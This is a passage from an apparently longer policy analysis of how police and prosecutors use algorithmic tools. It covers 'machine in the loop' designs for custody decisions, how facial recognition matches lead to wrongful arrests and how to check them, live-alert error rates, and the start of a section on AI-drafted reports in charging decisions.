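The quality of the tool may matter as much. People in these studies resisted scores that predict rather poorly, and that judges could see failing. Most of the older evidence of automation bias comes from places like cockpits and hospitals, where, as Selten and colleagues note, people have worked for years with highly reliable systems. If people defer more as tools become more reliable, an officer whose last 200 alerts were all correct will find it hard to look closely at the next one. Selten and colleagues call for experiments in which police use a reliable system repeatedly.

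## The case for a machine in the loop

People made many police and prosecution decisions before software was involved. Custody sergeants, for example, were deciding whom to release long before anyone wrote software to score prisoners, and they would go on deciding without it. The phrase "human in the loop" is misleading for such decisions because it suggests an automated process to which somebody has added a person. A machine in the loop is an arrangement that starts from a decision a person already makes and adds an algorithm as one input. People who prefer this description think it leads to better designs, because the designer has to ask what would help the sergeant instead of what is left for the sergeant to do.

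### Where the phrase comes from

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, explain the difference with two systems. In one, software chooses which videos to recommend, and people correct it when it picks something unsuitable. In the other, a doctor prescribes steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the pain is acute and has to come first, or change it because she realises that the patient never mentioned the diabetes. Without the software, the doctor would still be treating the patient.

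A simple test, then, is whether anybody would still make the decision without the algorithm. Custody and charging decisions pass easily, but a stop that happens only because a camera raised an alert fails.

Police forces and prosecution services do not appear to use "machine in the loop" for their own work. The nearest documented phrase is "algorithm in the loop", which Green and Chen introduced in 2019 for experiments on pretrial release, which judges decide. They wanted researchers to study how a score changes human decisions instead of looking for the best prediction. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses "machine-in-the-loop" for decision support in general and credits Green and Chen. Others have since applied the term to medicine and education. *The global landscape of academic guidelines for generative AI* (2024) sensibly warns that the timing of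 the machine's contribution can matter a great deal, so neither arrangement deserves blanket support.

Computer scientists have similar slogans. In *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology), Ben Shneiderman proposes "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" and complains that "human in the loop" often implies only a grudging acceptance of human control. *AI in the Loop* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, says the phrase suggests a system that may occasionally consult a person but essentially doesn't need one. The institute's faculty prefer "AI in the loop", with humans in charge.

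Within policing, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, comes close to the idea of a machine in the loop without using the term. His *Should police AI have discretion?* asks whether a given system makes decisions or supports them. The older picture of a human in the loop is still common, though. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) reports that some staff at a law enforcement agency were happy to be "in the loop" in the sense of giving feedback from which the system could learn.

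### The arguments for starting with the human decision

When the officer's decision comes first, whoever wants to add software has to justify it, rather than the officer having to justify departing from the software. Natarajan and colleagues want designers to settle, before anyone uses a system, whether a task people already perform needs AI, whether AI would make the work faster or better, what could go wrong, and how to measure the improvement. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports research that found police AI valuable for uses such as transcription and crime analysis, but only where it had a clearly defined problem to solve and a robust evaluation.

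A weakness of this argument is that nobody ever made sergeants pass such a test. A force that demands proof only from the software will preserve whatever mistakes its sergeants were already making, so it needs to measure their unaided decisions too.

That leads to a separate argument, about what to measure. A vendor will usually report how accurate the model is. Green and Chen think this is of only indirect concern, because a risk score does nothing until somebody acts on it. Green and Chen set out three principles for judging the people who use a score:

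- Accuracy: they should predict better with the algorithm than without it.
- Reliability: they should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm are doing, and rely on it more or less accordingly.
- Fairness: they should respond to it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

In their own experiments, people reliably met only the first.

A tool's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much it improves decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that sergeants alone make the right decision in 75 cases out of 100, and a tool alone would be right in 80. If the sergeants mostly follow the tool when they already agree with it, they may reach only 76 with its help. A less accurate tool, right in only 70 cases, might still raise them to 82, provided that it errs in different cases from the sergeants and they can tell when it is wrong. Natarajan and colleagues therefore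 consider it essential to compare the whole process with and without the AI, which engineers call an ablation study.

A police force also cannot assume that an officer working with a tool will do better than either would alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. People using a tool can do worse than the tool alone and still do better than they would unaided, as Green and Chen's online workers did with risk scores. Whether that improvement is enough depends on whether anyone would accept the tool deciding alone.

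An AI tool can change how people decide without changing how many decisions they get right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, with different kinds of AI help or none. It measured separately how well people could tell the cases apart and how ready they were to answer yes. A police evaluation should do the same, because a tool that makes sergeants readier to detain might leave the total number of mistakes unchanged while more people who would have caused no trouble spend the night in a cell.

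Another argument concerns responsibility. Shneiderman holds that people, not machines, are responsible for the results, and must therefore be able to anticipate what the machine will do. Sampson mentions a survey asking the public whether they fear that police will blame AI when something goes wrong. It is harder for an officer to blame AI after writing down a decision and the reasons for it. But a tool can still mislead a careful officer, so a signature doesn't show that the officer alone was at fault.

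The most important argument for prosecutors seems to be that the official should frame the question. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, co-written by a former prosecutor, describes a 2021 case in Albuquerque in which someone fired from a car near a sheriff's deputy. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the shots but did not show the shooter, and no bullet hit the deputy's vehicle. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but in New Mexico that charge requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill. Courts there will not infer that intent merely from the firing of a gun, and the defence could have called the shots a warning. She instead charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, which she could prove and which carried a comparable sentence.

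Most of her work was deciding what to ask. A tool that estimated the chance of convicting the man of attempted murder might have been perfectly accurate and still have missed the better charge. Risk scores can narrow a custody decision in the same way, by shifting the sergeant's attention from what should happen to a prisoner tonight to whether the prisoner is high risk.

### Ways to put the judgment first

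The most direct method is to have the officer record a provisional judgment before the software shows its output. In Green and Chen's experiments, this improved accuracy slightly and fairness by more. Miller describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including having them decide first. People accepted somewhat fewer wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not differ significantly, and they liked these methods least.

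Miller also describes Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If police officers are similar, which nobody seems to have tested, a provisional judgment will help mainly when the next step is to challenge it.

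Deciding first also keeps officers in practice. The New Atlantis points out that junior prosecutors learn their trade by doing the work that AI shortens and having supervisors correct it. But an officer who knows a score is coming can type anything to reach the next screen, and one who has thought about the case may not want to change the entry for fear of looking indecisive. A force would therefore have to store the first entry unaltered and treat changes of mind as normal.

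The software could instead show its output only on request. This suits an officer who has a particular question, such as whether a prisoner has missed court before, and it spares everyone else the distraction. But people who need advice may not know they need it. The Colombian police captains who adjusted worst for unreported crime were also quick to reject an algorithm that did it for them, and there is little reason to think they would have asked for one. An officer who didn't ask also looks negligent if the prisoner later hurts somebody, so a voluntary tool may soon become compulsory in practice.

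*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) considers an algorithm that works out when to offer advice instead of offering it in every case. If such software normally warns a police sergeant about dangerous prisoners, the sergeant may take a blank screen to mean that a prisoner is safe.

Software can also give a second opinion after a decision is made but before it takes effect, as with the doctor's prescription. The New Atlantis proposes something like this for charging: software would compare cases with the office's approved policy and flag departures, and prosecutors would have to explain whether each was sound judgment or a lapse. Sampson suggests that AI could set out the likely impact of a proposed police action and the alternatives, so that the officer can check whether the action is proportionate. A second opinion given at this stage cannot influence the original decision,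 and it takes up time only when the two disagree. But by then the officer has committed to an answer and may defend it.

The Dane County trial gives some idea of what such a system would do with an ordinary risk tool. Going by the hearings where the judge did not see the score, the system would have flagged 30% of the judge's decisions. In about two thirds of those, the tool's recommendation was the harsher option, although the tool was already too harsh. A force should work out the same figures from old cases before it switches the system on. It should also have the software query decisions to detain as readily as decisions to release, or the queries will push decisions in one direction.

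The furthest step is to give information without a recommendation. Miller compares two friends: Bluster, who tells you what to do and then defends it, and Prudence, who waits for you to propose something and then gives evidence for and against it. When he described them in a talk, only three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster. He argues that ordinary decision software resembles Bluster, and that making people decide first only delays the recommendation. Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, narrows the options if it can and then lets the user examine each. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights three and lists the features for and against whichever one the doctor picks.

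Experiments on this approach have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw a recommendation followed the model about 74% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for people who saw only evidence for and against each option. But the evidence group also rejected more of the model's correct answers, 24% compared with 18%. People who saw an explanation but no recommendation avoided the model's mistakes nearly as well as the evidence group, but rejected 41% of its correct answers. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and people paid limited attention to the evidence. Miller had foreseen that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. Weighing evidence also takes more effort, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes about its use in medicine, and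 some people will prefer a simple answer. Most of Miller's audience liked Prudence, but perhaps because they did not have to do that work themselves.

A display without a recommendation is still not neutral. A list of eleven arrests can push a sergeant towards detention as strongly as a red banner, even if none of the arrests led to a charge.

Under any of these arrangements, a force can still ask for written reasons whether or not the officer agrees with the software. This is less work when the officer decides first, because the officer has already written reasons before seeing the output and only needs to add what changed and why, or a line saying that nothing did. The writing is still a burden on a busy night, but a supervisor knows that the officer did not copy the first set of reasons from the software.

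### A custody decision in both arrangements

In a hypothetical case, the police have charged a 24-year-old woman with stealing tools from a building site. It is four in the afternoon. The custody sergeant may hold her until court opens in the morning if he reasonably believes she would otherwise miss her hearing.

| Step | Human in the loop | Machine in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The software rates her "high risk of missing court" and recommends holding her. | The sergeant considers what it would take to get her to court. He could release her on plain bail, set conditions, or hold her. |
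| Inquiry | He looks for a reason to reject the recommendation. She has a job and a permanent address, but he can't tell whether the score already counts them. | He talks to her and skims her file. She has a job and a permanent address. |
| First judgment | He records none. | He enters "plain bail" with two sentences of reasons. |
| Output | The rating has been on the screen from the start. | The software lists facts for and against plain bail. She has lived at the same address for four years. She missed two hearings last year, both at half past nine in the morning. |
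| Follow-up | He has nothing specific to ask her about. | He had overlooked the missed hearings and asks about them. She works nights and slept through both. |
| Decision | He accepts the recommendation and holds her. | He releases her on condition that she spends the night before the hearing at her sister's. The sister agrees to wake her. |
| Record | "Recommendation accepted." | His first decision, the fact that changed it, and his final reasons. |

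The software is useful in the right-hand column. The sergeant's first decision was careless, and on plain bail she could easily have slept through a third hearing. In the left-hand column, the software has the same two missed hearings in its data but converts them into a rating, so the sergeant never learns the one fact that would let him solve the problem. If he had distrusted and overridden the rating, he would probably have given her plain bail, which would also have been a mistake.

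The process in the right-hand column takes longer, perhaps by twenty minutes, and would not always end in release. If she had no sister and no explanation for the missed hearings, the sergeant might still decide to hold her, and the record would show why.

### Objections

One objection is that this is only a relabelling. Green and Chen define "algorithm-in-the-loop" settings as ones where a person rather than an algorithm makes the final decision, which is also true of the left-hand column. An agency could therefore adopt the new phrase without changing any of its screens. Agencies have a strong motive to do so, since they already gain from describing decisions made with their systems as human. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews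 their output. Saying "the human decides and the AI only assists" would serve that purpose even better. *Humanwashing* argues for dropping the loop metaphor altogether, because it does not help anyone understand what a particular decision requires.

The objection is right about the phrase, but it doesn't apply to the design changes, which an inspector can verify. The inspector can check whether the system stores a judgment made before the output appeared, and whether the force has compared decisions made with and without the tool. A force that can show neither has adopted the phrase without the changes.

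A harder problem is that some tools start the case, so no human judgment comes before them. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans records from licence plate readers and flags vehicles for a stop if where and how they travel seems suspicious. It also relays an account of a woman on a road trip through several states who was not under suspicion until her driving pattern was flagged. An officer pulled her over in September 2025 and told her about the flag. Computer Weekly points out that with live facial recognition, too, the system recognises the person before the officer does.

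An officer could still form an independent view before the stop, for example by following the car to see whether the driver does anything illegal, but the officer is only watching that car because of the alert, and most drivers will break some traffic rule if police follow them for long enough. A machine in the loop therefore does not seem possible here. These tools create decisions that nobody was making before, so the police have to justify the automated process itself, including why anyone should come under suspicion in this way.

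Having the human judge first may also entrench human bias. A sergeant who is harsher with young Black men will be harsher in his provisional judgment, and may then trust the software only when it agrees with him. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a user's confirmation bias can affect their trust in the AI. Green and Chen's fairness result suggests otherwise, but their participants were online workers without years of habit. Recording first judgments does make such a pattern visible, because a force can compare them by race before any software has influenced them. A force can sometimes also keep race out of the first judgment, as prosecutors who use race-blind charging try to do, but not when the sergeant making it is looking at the prisoner.

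The new procedure also takes time. In *From Evidence to Decision*, people who worked from evidence took no longer than people who received a recommendation, but they did not have to interview anyone. If a custody suite handles 30 people a day and the procedure adds ten minutes to each case, the force needs five more hours of a sergeant's time every day. Miller thinks evaluative AI suits decisions with medium or high stakes that come up fairly rarely and allow time to explore the options. The stakes of a night in a cell are high enough, but custody decisions are not rare. A force might use the full procedure only for prisoners whom the sergeant is inclined to hold, where a mistake would deprive someone of their liberty. It would then miss some of the dangerous people whom sergeants release too readily.

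Finally, if the tool is more accurate than the officer, giving it less weight will cause errors. The results of *From Evidence to Decision* allow a rough calculation, assuming people would follow and reject any model at the rates found there. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would make about 23 mistakes in 100 cases if they saw its recommendation and 27 if they saw only evidence. With a model that is right 60% of the time, they would make 40 and 36. The two displays would lead to equally many mistakes when the model is right about three quarters of the time. Someone who always copied the 90% model would make ten mistakes. The rates would surely shift as people got used to a better model, but the case for showing a tool's answer would still grow stronger as the tool became more accurate.

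Risk scores are not much better than officers at the whole decision. Green and Chen's algorithm, given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A risk score also covers only part of what a custody sergeant has to decide. If a tool were much better than officers at the whole decision, the case for a machine in the loop would have to rest on responsibility and the law, and its supporters should admit that the extra mistakes made by leaving the decision to officers would harm some people.

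Natarajan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid using one arrangement for everything. Automation works best on well-defined questions, which are often part of broader questions that are not well defined. Identifying drugs that interact badly is fairly well defined, for example, while diagnosing a patient is not. In the custody case, software could count the woman's missed hearings and list their times, probably better than a tired sergeant skimming a file. Whether she should spend the night in a cell depends on her shifts, her sister and how much risk of a missed hearing would justify holding her. This division only works if the court records are correct, so she should also be able to say if one of those hearings was somebody else's.

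## Checking a facial recognition match before an arrest

A candidate match, unlike a risk score, is a claim about the past, and records from employers, phone companies and banks can often show within a day whether it is right. This makes a nominal human role harder to excuse here than in a custody decision. In most of the wrongful arrests described below, nobody seems to have looked for such records in time. Instead, officers looked again at the face or asked a witness to look at it.

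*Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, says that in England and Wales someone trained to use the software runs the search for investigators. In the United States, a detective may run it alone. Each step from the image to the arrest can include a real check or only a nominal one.

| Step | A real check | How it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the image | Somebody refuses to search with images that are too poor. | The operator searches with whatever arrives, or swaps the image until a face comes back. |
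| Run the search | The force knows how often its software returns strangers at the chosen threshold, and for which groups. | The operator lowers the threshold or tries another database until somebody appears. |
| Compare the faces | A trained examiner who hasn't seen the scores compares features, and may answer "none of these". | The examiner picks the best of the list. |
| Treat the result as a lead | The investigator learns how many candidates there were and what nobody has checked yet. | The file says that the software "identified" the suspect. |
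| Seek corroboration | The investigator looks for evidence that could rule the person out. | A colleague looks at the same two photos and agrees. |
| Arrest or apply for a warrant | Whoever decides hears about the search and the evidence against the match. | The application mentions only what fits. |

### The image and the search

The software needs a fairly clear picture of a face, and detectives often don't have one. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report for Georgetown University's law school, Clare Garvie describes a 2017 case in which the New York Police Department (NYPD) had a poor image of a man stealing beer from a shop. Searching with it produced no useful matches. A detective who thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. The detective picked a man from the results, and officers arrested him. Anyone who checked the match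 against the Harrelson photo was testing the man's resemblance to Harrelson rather than to the thief.

The practice seems to have continued. In November 2026 New York's Department of Investigation, the city's watchdog, reported on the NYPD's use of facial recognition, including about 26,000 searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division in 2025. According to *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, NYPD investigators had used public photos of well-known people as stand-ins, against NYPD policy.

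HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report in the same month on retrospective searches, which use images taken earlier rather than a live camera. Its auditors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account. Blur weakens the human check as well as the software because it removes small differences, like a scar or the shape of an ear, that would let an examiner tell two similar men apart.

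The share of searches that return a possible match depends heavily on the threshold. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police chiefs had raised the threshold on the national database after learning that the software was biased. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the HMICFRS figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). A force could raise that percentage by lowering the threshold, so it is not a success rate.

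Searches return strangers' faces more often for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm behind the national database by searching for people who were not in the test database, so any face returned was a stranger's. At one setting, the algorithm returned a face in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9%. An operator should therefore be readier to answer "none of these" when the image shows a Black woman, but will only know this if the force tells them.

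A bigger gallery also makes the software more likely to match a stranger who resembles the suspect. Under the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department compares images with arrest and parole photos. To search anywhere else, an investigator needs one of three senior officials to approve the particular case. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents many New York defendants, alleges that police have searched beyond this gallery despite the limit. If police turn to social media whenever the first gallery produces no match, the software will eventually find someone who looks like the suspect.

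### Comparing two unfamiliar faces

People are worse at comparing strangers' faces than at recognising their friends, though they tend to assume they are equally good at both. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the kind of candidate list that software produces when it screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to find the person in the list or say that the person wasn't there. With adult faces, they made mistakes more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

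That is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on the detective's own visual judgment. It also suggests that years on the job don't help much without proper training, or perhaps without selecting people with a talent for faces.

Knowing the machine's answer makes the comparison less independent. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or as two different people. Most labels were right, but in all three experiments people were less accurate when a label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin explained why in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). Their volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with labels as without them, so they were still looking at the faces. But when a pair was labelled "same person", they needed less resemblance to agree.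 The effect was the same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human.

An officer can study two photographs carefully and still give the software's answer too much weight. The finding about human labels also matters because police procedures often add a second checker who knows the first one's decision. The EU's future two-person rule is meant to prevent this.

Pairing people with a very accurate machine does not solve this. In experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2023), people who saw the answers of a highly accurate simulated system compared faces better than they did unaided, but worse than the system alone. Phillips and colleagues (2018) got much better results by having forensic examiners and algorithms rate the same pairs of faces separately, then combining the ratings. The combined ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm were more accurate than those of two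 examiners.

Police can't copy this design exactly, because the examiner sees only faces that the software returned. They can hide the similarity scores, shuffle the candidates, and include some lists that contain only strangers, so that "none of these" is an ordinary answer. Most volunteers in the labelling experiments were not professionals, and trained examiners may resist labels better. But a detective with an unsolved case and one promising face would probably still be influenced by a label.

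More than 8,000 New York searches in a year, about a third of the total, went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp. The public was supposed to be able to rely on that review, but it is hard to say how much protection was lost by skipping it. A supervisor who reads the analyst's conclusion before looking at the photos is in much the same position as Howard's volunteers. Supervisors could catch many more errors if they compared the faces before reading the conclusion.

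British police arrested a man named Choudhury after a retrospective facial recognition search, and he complained of racial profiling. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force rejected the complaint because officers had made their own assessment of the images before arresting him. This did not reassure Choudhury. The officers probably did assess the images, but only after the software had picked him out, and they used no information that the software didn't have.

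### What a good comparison leaves behind

Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, and the offender is in the database in 500 of them (these figures are invented). The software returns 450 of these offenders. It also returns 120 strangers, all in searches where the offender isn't in the database. This means 79% of the 570 matches are right.

A reviewer then compares the faces and rejects 60% of the strangers and 10% of the offenders. This leaves 405 offenders and 48 strangers, so 89% of the remaining matches are correct. The reviewer has a real role because they spare 72 innocent people a police visit or an arrest, though they also discard 45 good leads. But if officers arrested everyone who was left, more than one arrest in ten would be of the wrong person.

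The result also depends on how often the offender is in the database at all, which the reviewer can't see. If the offender is there in only 100 of 1,000 searches, the same software and reviewer would let through 81 offenders and about 86 strangers, so just over half of the approved matches would be wrong. The true share is hard to know, but it may sometimes be low. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. Poor images and cautious operators could explain part of the low rate.

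More training in comparing faces would help, but with diminishing returns. The strangers who pass a good review are the ones who do look like the offender, and a third or fourth person looking at the same photos will tend to make the same mistake. Someone needs evidence from outside the photos to separate the 48 from the 405.

### Turning a lead into evidence

Nearly every force has a rule that a match is only a lead. HMICFRS found that some investigators in England and Wales "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match.

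Officials asked for this inspection after tests found bias in the software. The report suggests that most investigators probably check the match, but that a force cannot assume they do. It is vague about how many check, and a precise count may be impossible because police do not always log their searches. If nobody records that a search produced the suspect's name, neither a supervisor nor a defence lawyer can later ask what other evidence there was.

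Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the data protection regulator's audits also found that forces complied less well in retrospective searches than in live use. This is a little surprising, since a detective with an old image has far more time than an officer on the street. Perhaps forces comply better in live use because it attracts protesters and journalists, unlike a search in a back office. In the week before the inspectors published, the government promised a new independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

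Corroboration is useful when it would probably look different if the suspect were an uninvolved person who happened to resemble the offender. Phone location data, fingerprints, a shift record, or a stolen item in the suspect's flat would all meet this test. A second photograph of the suspect would not, because someone who looks like the offender in a custody photo will look like him on Facebook too.

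Police in Fargo, North Dakota, appear to have made this mistake with a woman from Tennessee. A detective compared the image of a bank fraudster with the woman's driving licence and social media pictures and thought they matched. She spent more than three months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. A detective could have asked for those records before seeking her arrest. ID Tech reports that the city is now being sued.

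The evidence against a match is sometimes even easier to find. In April 2025, New York police looking for a man of about 5 feet 6 inches arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2, for public lewdness. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, he spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, including his. In Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*, the NYPD says it never arrests someone on the basis of a match alone.

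That may be literally true of Williams's arrest, because the victim had also picked his photo from a line-up.

### Why a witness who picks a lookalike adds little

In an ordinary photo line-up, the police put a suspect's photo among photos of five or more other people, called fillers, who fit the witness's description. The suspect is there because of other evidence, such as a car registered in his name. If he is innocent, there is no reason to expect him to look more like the offender than the fillers do, so a witness who picks him gives the police new evidence.

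If a face search led police to an innocent man, a witness is more likely to pick him from a lineup than any of the fillers. The software chose him from perhaps millions of people because he looks like the offender, while the fillers only fit a general description, such as Black men in their thirties with beards. An honest witness with a decent memory will tend to pick the face closest to the one she remembers, which is his. In effect she repeats the software's comparison, using her memory instead of a camera image. Afterwards she may also remember his face as the one she saw at the scene, which makes her more confident in court but no more likely to be right.

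Some witnesses never saw the culprit in person, so they have no memory to compare with the photo. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after a woman who worked for a security contractor picked his photo. She had seen the thief only on the shop's video. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to put anyone in a line-up based on a facial recognition match alone.

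The "93% match" arrest in the Jacksonville area of Florida followed the same course. Police accused a man of trying to lure a child in a restaurant several hours' drive from his home. Local reports say that two witnesses picked his picture from a photo line-up, which gave the police two apparent corroborations of the match. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that the police relied too heavily on a faulty match, made in 2023, and arrested him eight months later (Waagmeester, 2026, *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). The police could have used those eight months to check where he had been that day.

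Continuing the invented example, suppose witnesses pick the real offender 60% of the time. They might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if he looked no more like the offender than the five fillers did, but they pick him 30% of the time because he is a lookalike. Suppose also that an independent check, such as phone records, supports the match for 80% of offenders and 5% of innocent suspects.

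| Matches that remain | Offenders | Strangers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 450 | 120 | 79% |
| After the reviewer | 405 | 48 | 89% |
| After the reviewer and a line-up with a lookalike | 243 | 14 | 94% |
| After the reviewer and an independent check | 324 | 2 | 99% |

The line-up has some value, but it loses many more offenders than the independent check and still leaves six times as many innocent people facing arrest. If an ordinary suspect had taken the place of the lookalike, the line-up would have left about five strangers facing arrest instead of 14. The independent check also drops 81 offenders whom the reviewer had correctly approved, though the detective can keep looking for other evidence in those cases.

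### What the judge gets to see

An American judge who reads a warrant application is the last person able to stop a wrongful arrest, but knows only what the detective has written. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter that summarises the complaint, reports that the search in Osorio's case returned two different men. One was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and appeared in an old booking photo. The other appeared in a Facebook profile. According to the complaint, both were Black men with facial hair but otherwise looked very different. At least one of them had to be the wrong man, which was reason enough to keep investigating.

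On 6 November 2026 the federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to believe nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. The judge also refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued personally unless they violated clearly established law.

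The court was deciding only whether the case may continue, so it took Osorio's allegations as true, and other courts need not follow its ruling. It also did not decide how much corroboration is enough. If the complaint is accurate, the detective had none, which makes the case fairly easy. The Florida police had two witnesses. A court that asked only whether any corroboration existed would probably have accepted them, even though both may have been influenced by the same resemblance that produced the software match.

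A judge would have a real decision to make if the applicant for a warrant disclosed that the name came from a face search, attached the image, and listed the other candidates and any facts that don't fit. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Officers in England and Wales usually arrest without a warrant, so a supervisor would have to ask for the same information, and the form could require it before the arrest rather than after.

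### Live alerts

With a live camera, the operator has to compare the faces in the time it takes someone to walk past. Officers who stop the person can then ask for a name and identification, so they still have a chance to correct a mistake before an arrest, though not before a public and possibly humiliating stop.

The best evidence on how operators perform comes from London. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials for an independent report published in 2019. They were able to analyse 42 alerts. Operators judged 16 of them not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly matched.

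So the operators were really checking the matches. Nobody could verify their 16 rejections, because officers never spoke to those people. If all 16 were correct, the operators caught 16 of 30 mistakes, or 53%, which is not far from the 60% in the invented example. Again this was not enough, because nearly two thirds of the people stopped were the wrong ones. Fussey and Murray thought officers worked with a presumption to intervene, treating an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a clear reason not to. The trial was meant to test the technology, which probably encouraged this.

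The software has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts. Western Australia's police reported similar results from a five-month trial in 2026, with 1,380,882 faces scanned, 122 arrests and nine false alerts. A person reviewed each alert, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026).

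These figures give very different error rates depending on whether they are calculated per face or per alert. Nine mistakes in 1.38 million faces is about one in 153,000. If the only correct alerts were 122 separate ones that led to the 122 arrests, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. An officer deciding how far to trust the next alert needs the rate per alert, since the rate per face describes the risk to a commuter. Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their rate.

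Neither rate measures how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer catches. Nine wrong alerts could mean the software made nine mistakes, or that it made 50 and the reviewer stopped 41. To tell the difference, a force has to record every alert the reviewer rejects, and why, before anyone approaches the person in the street.

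## Charging decisions and reports drafted by AI

A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone relies on a police file, which may contain an arrest report drafted by software as well as a face match. She did not see the incident and may never meet the suspect, so even with full authority over the case, she can base her decision on a sentence that a machine wrote and nobody checked.

### What a prosecutor has to judge

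Both parts of the English charging test, the prospect of conviction and the public interest, call for judgment. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, prosecutors ask whether any other material might undermine the evidence. To assess the public interest, they consider how serious the offence was, how much the suspect was to blame, how young the suspect is, and whether a prosecution would be proportionate. Under Washington State's charging law, prosecutors should normally charge a crime against a person if the evidence would justify a conviction even against the most plausible defence they can foresee.

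A program trained on old cases could estimate how often similar ones ended in conviction. That would help prosecutors a little in judging whether the evidence is strong enough, though the verdict may depend on what the jury thinks of one witness. It would not help them judge whether prosecuting is in the public interest, because that doesn't depend on how often they win such cases.

Software might reduce inconsistency in charging, which is a real problem. *Filing and Disposition Standards* (King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, 2026), the charging policy for the Seattle area, notes that a national commission found "dramatic variations" in how offices screened cases and recommended written guidelines to protect against arbitrariness.

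### Sorting evidence and suggesting charges

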